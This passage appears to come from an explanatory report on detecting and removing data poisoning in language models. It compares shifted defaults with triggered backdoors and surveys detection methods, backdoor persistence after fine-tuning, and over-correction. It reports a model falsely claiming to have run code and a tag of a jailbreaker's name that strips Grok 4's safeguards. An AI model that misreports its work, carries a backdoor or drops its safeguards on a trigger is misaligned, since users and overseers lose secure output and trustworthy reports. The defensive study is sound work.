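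Poison in a real dataset would usually be diluted far more than that. The method is therefore most promising for a company that receives a model fine-tuned on a small, specialised dataset. It is less useful for poison in pretraining data, because the developer has no version of the finished model from just before it was trained on the poison.

Haselhorst and colleagues detect backdoors by comparing a suspect model with a reference model, but a widespread default is difficult to detect this way. They train the reference to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because the trigger isn't in those prompts, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. If a shifted default appears on ordinary prompts, the reference will learn to copy it too, and the difference the tester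 is looking for will shrink.

The method may still detect a default tied to a rare topic. In Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked prompts about censored political subjects above most others. Its ranking scored 0.54 with one measure of difference and 0.30 with another, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.16. Censorship of a topic has no trigger by the definition used so far, but like a backdoor, it doesn't appear in most conversations.

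Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test a suspicion by training the model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour. They let only a small share of the trainable parameters change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the tendency learns the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't. Their score is

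R = behaviour after training the small share / behaviour after training all of them

Kane and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for that habit and 0.00 for two comparison behaviours, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. The test still has the reference problem, because it depends on comparison behaviours or models that the tester believes are normal. The tester also has to name the suspected behaviour. If that behaviour appears in 30% of ordinary answers, counting those answers is simpler.

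### Why clean training should work better without a trigger

Once a developer has found a shifted default, the surest remedy would be to retrain the model without the poison, but that is expensive and requires finding the poison. Further training on clean examples is cheaper, and in theory it should remove a shifted default more easily than it would remove a backdoor.

Take a script in which the model must choose between checking a certificate and skipping the check. In the simplest model of training, an example with the safe choice pushes the model towards that choice with a strength equal to

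1 − p(safe)

Clean training pushes against the unsafe choice with a strength equal to the probability that the model currently gives that choice. In the invented example, the strength is 0.30 for the model with the shifted default and 0.03 for the clean model. It is also 0.03 for the backdoored model, because the clean script doesn't contain the secret word. Clean training therefore pushes directly against the shifted default, but it pushes no harder on the backdoored model than on the clean one, so a backdoor can disappear only as a side effect of other changes.

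The push also weakens as the correction succeeds. When the unsafe rate has fallen to 4%, the push has a strength of only 0.04, so the last few percentage points take longer to remove. If the supposedly clean scripts skip the check 3% of the time, training will pull the model towards an unsafe rate of 3% rather than zero.

As with dilution before training, this works only if the clean examples include the same choice.

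### What further training has removed

The evidence on backdoors is mixed. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made their persistence a central concern. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of the behaviours planted in that study survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that make it misbehave. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites similar evidence that backdoors for writing vulnerable code survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. That reward may not depend on whether the model writes secure code.

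Fine-tuning on clean data weakens some backdoors much more than others. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that it reduced a simple backdoor's persistence to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, while backdoors designed to persist held up much better. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in AI agents still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one set of tasks and 100% on another after training on thousands of clean examples. Poisoned examples had made up half of the training data for the first set and a quarter for the second, so the behaviour was unusually well established.

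Huang and colleagues tested a remedy for developers who don't know the trigger. They planted a second, known backdoor in a model and then trained it away, hoping to remove the unknown one as well. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In another 19%, the first backdoor's trigger produced the second's behaviour. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all of the first backdoors that remained.

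Developers can see the unwanted choice a shifted default produces, so they can train against it directly. The evidence that this works is encouraging but incomplete. Later fine-tuning removed most of the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, although it didn't target those brands. Training on 10,000 ordinary chats also removed nearly all the hostility from Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o. Some hostility remained when the prompt included a Python formatting cue, mostly on two of the eight test questions.

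These experiments differ in their models, planted behaviours and clean data, so they don't show whether shifted defaults are easier to remove in general. A fair test would plant the same insecure habit in two copies of a model, one with a trigger and one without, and train both on the same secure code.

### Correcting code and facts

Training on secure code is a natural way to correct an insecure default, but the amount needed could be large. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 scripts skip a security check, and adding 3,860 poisoned scripts raises the unsafe rate to 30%. By the frequency formula, bringing the rate back to 3% would take about 125,000 additional safe scripts. A correction made during fine-tuning might need far fewer, because fine-tuning seems to count for much more than pretraining, judging by the experiments with planted words in poems.

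In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers after being fine-tuned on secure code as a control, with or without a classroom cue. The model had not been poisoned first, so this shows that secure code is safe to train on, but not that it repairs an insecure model.

Minder and colleagues ran a partial test for false facts, training small models on 40,000 documents that supported a false claim, such as bad advice on baking cakes, mixed with different amounts of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the planted belief in Llama 3.2 1B, but the belief weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Most of the added text presumably had nothing to do with the claim, so documents that state the correct fact should work better. The researchers added the ordinary text during the original training rather than afterwards, so the results may not apply to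 correcting a finished model.

In Rao and colleagues' experiment on financial advice, most of the rapid recovery depended on the length of the answers. A repaired model may have learned to make the safe choice only in answers that look like the corrective examples. Before declaring a repair complete, a developer should therefore test the model on requests that differ from those examples in length, format and wording.

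Correction can also go too far. A programmer connecting to a test machine may have a good reason to skip the certificate check. If every corrective script keeps the check on, the model may leave it on even when the programmer asks it not to. Similarly, training that suppresses a planted brand could leave the model reluctant to recommend a good product. The developer therefore has to test whether the model does these things too rarely as well as too often.

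Other remedies damage unrelated abilities. After one version of the clean-up, the success rate of Huang and colleagues' agents on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of a model, on models with triggered behaviours. Removing half of certain components reduced planted negative sentiment from 46% to about 26%, but scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 58% to about 44%. When they removed 90%, the negative sentiment became more common than before, and the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing.

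### Why a shift doesn't reveal intent

If a model skips the certificate check in 30% of scripts and a suitable reference does so in 3%, the developer has good evidence that the default shifted, but either a saboteur or a careless contractor could have caused the shift.

Detection methods built for planted behaviours also find behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues' method picked out Qwen's habit of claiming to have run code in the same way as the habits they had planted. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted the Qwen habit. Hughes and colleagues warn that a phrase that reliably sets off bad behaviour is evidence that the behaviour is possible, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger.

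Even a working trigger can arise by accident. Banerjee describes how Pliny the Liberator, who publishes prompts that defeat models' safeguards, gave Grok 4 a backdoor. Grok's training data included many of Pliny's posts on X, and a short tag with Pliny's name was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny meant to poison the model.

The developer can correct the default without knowing what shifted it. But if an attacker was responsible, they may also have shifted other defaults that nobody has measured, so the developer still needs to trace the data and check everything else from the same source.
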